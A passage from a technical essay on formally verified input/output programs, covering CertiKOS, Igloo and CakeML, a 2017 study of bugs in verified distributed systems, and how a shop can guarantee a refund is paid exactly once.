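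The resulting theorem covers any program that they can verify with these rules and that uses `putchar` and its counterpart for reading, `getchar`. It guarantees that, at every point in a run, the program's communication so far is an initial part of a sequence that its specification allows. The proof no longer depends on axioms about the two calls, but it still assumes that CertiKOS correctly switches between the program and the core of the operating system. Mansky and colleagues estimate that they are more than halfway to a proof about the complete system.

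They also found that the same event can mean different things on the two sides of the boundary. CertiKOS stores incoming characters in a buffer and discards new ones when the buffer is full. Suppose somebody types 1, 3 and 2, and the system drops the 3. The program prints the totals 1 and 3 instead of 1, 4 and 6, although both proofs are correct. For `getchar`, the researchers prove that each character the program receives corresponds to a different one that arrived earlier, but not that every character that arrives will reach the program. Similarly, a billing service proven never to execute a request twice could still lose the request.

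Two proofs can also divide the same activity into events differently. In *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\**, a file operation is specified to add exactly one event to the program's trace, recording the operation, its argument and its result. A proof about the disk would have to relate that event to what happens on the disk. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, includes a step for handling such mismatches. In one of its examples, a single event in the design receives a message, processes it and sends another. The program's network library has separate functions for sending and receiving, so Igloo divides the event to match them and requires a proof that the divided version still follows the design. A proof about refunds would need a similar division and proof if its model paid a customer in one event while the real payment takes five steps.

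According to Mansky and colleagues, the developers of CakeML, a functional language, have gone further down the stack, connecting programs that perform input and output to a verified compiler and verified hardware. The language takes specifications of its external functions as parameters, and lower-level proofs show that the functions satisfy them. These proofs cover a machine whose designers worked together. The payment provider would need to supply similar proofs for its own servers.

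### Where the assumptions failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, using a protocol that determines how the servers stay consistent. The researchers read code, injected network and disk faults, and compared the systems with one another. They found 16 bugs:

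| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | An old network message arrived twice and overwrote newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool treated a crash of the prover as a successful proof |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't require the server to ignore repeated requests |
| Protocols | 0 | |

They spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, but found none in the verified systems. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used or mature systems without such proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. They caution against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, the result suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

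All 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about what lay outside the proof. Five concerned communication, three disks and three resource limits. Verdi's server treated the result of one `recv` call as a complete request, but the operating system may deliver a request in pieces, and a partial request crashed the server. The server also separated commands with line breaks but did not check for them in a client's text, so a client could put several commands into one request. The equivalent in the shop would be one invocation leading to several executions that don't appear in the caller's types.

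Another bug in Verdi resembles a timeout reported as a failure. When the server restarted, it tried to open the file containing its saved state. If this failed for any reason, even a temporary shortage of memory, the server treated the file as missing. It then answered requests as though the saved operations had never happened.

The requirement missing from IronFleet's specification is the closest to the problem of duplicate refunds. IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests and executed them only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. Both sides had a reasonable point, but a shop could not have relied on the verification to ensure that each refund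 was paid only once.

The tool failures show that assumptions can also interact. IronFleet's package included libraries that didn't match its prover, so the prover crashed. The build tool failed to detect the crash message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. A mismatched library would normally have caused an obvious failure, but combined with the build tool's bug, it made every program appear verified.

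Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern by redundancy. A verified component can violate its specification only if both the code and its verification have matching flaws, whereas one bug is enough in unverified code. They observe that the code responsible for the bugs was typically a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on, which suggests where the shop should test first. The test tools they built around these boundaries could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

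The counts don't show whether the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier were sound, because the study excluded bugs in those parts of the trusted base. Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are also too few to estimate a general failure rate. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 C compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. They say it found no problems in the verification tools themselves, so the distribution of bugs probably varies with the kind of system.

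### From invocation to outcome

The shop could extend its claim with proofs about the lower layers. It could replace the C library with a verified one, run it on a verified operating system, and prove, rather than assume, that each call to `refund` sends only copies of one request with one key. But the shop can't prove anything about the provider's server. Even if the provider published a proof, the shop would have to trust that the provider runs the program the proof covers.

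The billing service can enforce a contract that gives an upper bound with less work. Suppose the provider issues an access key and rejects any refund that would take the key's daily total above 500 cents. The bound then holds even if the agent is hostile, the C library corrupts memory or the tool server resends requests forever. Of the five uncertain assumptions, only those about the billing service and the bank remain. With the invented figures, the union bound rises from 0.90 to 0.96. An unbounded step higher up no longer matters, because every refund is checked against the limit. This works only if the agent, the C library and the tool server can't obtain another access key with a higher limit.

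The limit doesn't show that the customer was paid, since a service that refuses every refund also satisfies it. For evidence that the refund happened, the shop needs an answer from whoever keeps the ledger. The shop in the example by Drossopoulou and colleagues can read its own account balance.

Here the ledger belongs to the provider, so the program can check it only if the provider offers a query. Trofimov and Novikov explain that participants in older transaction systems run a recovery protocol that eventually settles a doubtful outcome. An outside tool doesn't take part in such a protocol, so it has to offer something else, such as a status query or a lasting acknowledgement.

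An ordinary status query can mislead the shop if the request is merely late. A query that settles the outcome would work like this:

```
settleStatus(k)
  if the refund for k is in the ledger:   answer Executed, with its receipt
  otherwise:                              mark k as cancelled,

then answer Cancelled
```

The provider must check the ledger and cancel the key in one step, and it must reject any copy of the request that arrives afterwards. If the provider replies "Cancelled", the shop can safely send a new request with a new key, because the old request can no longer execute. If the provider replies "Executed", the shop can close the claim as far as the provider's ledger is concerned. If the reply gets lost, the shop can ask again and get the same answer.
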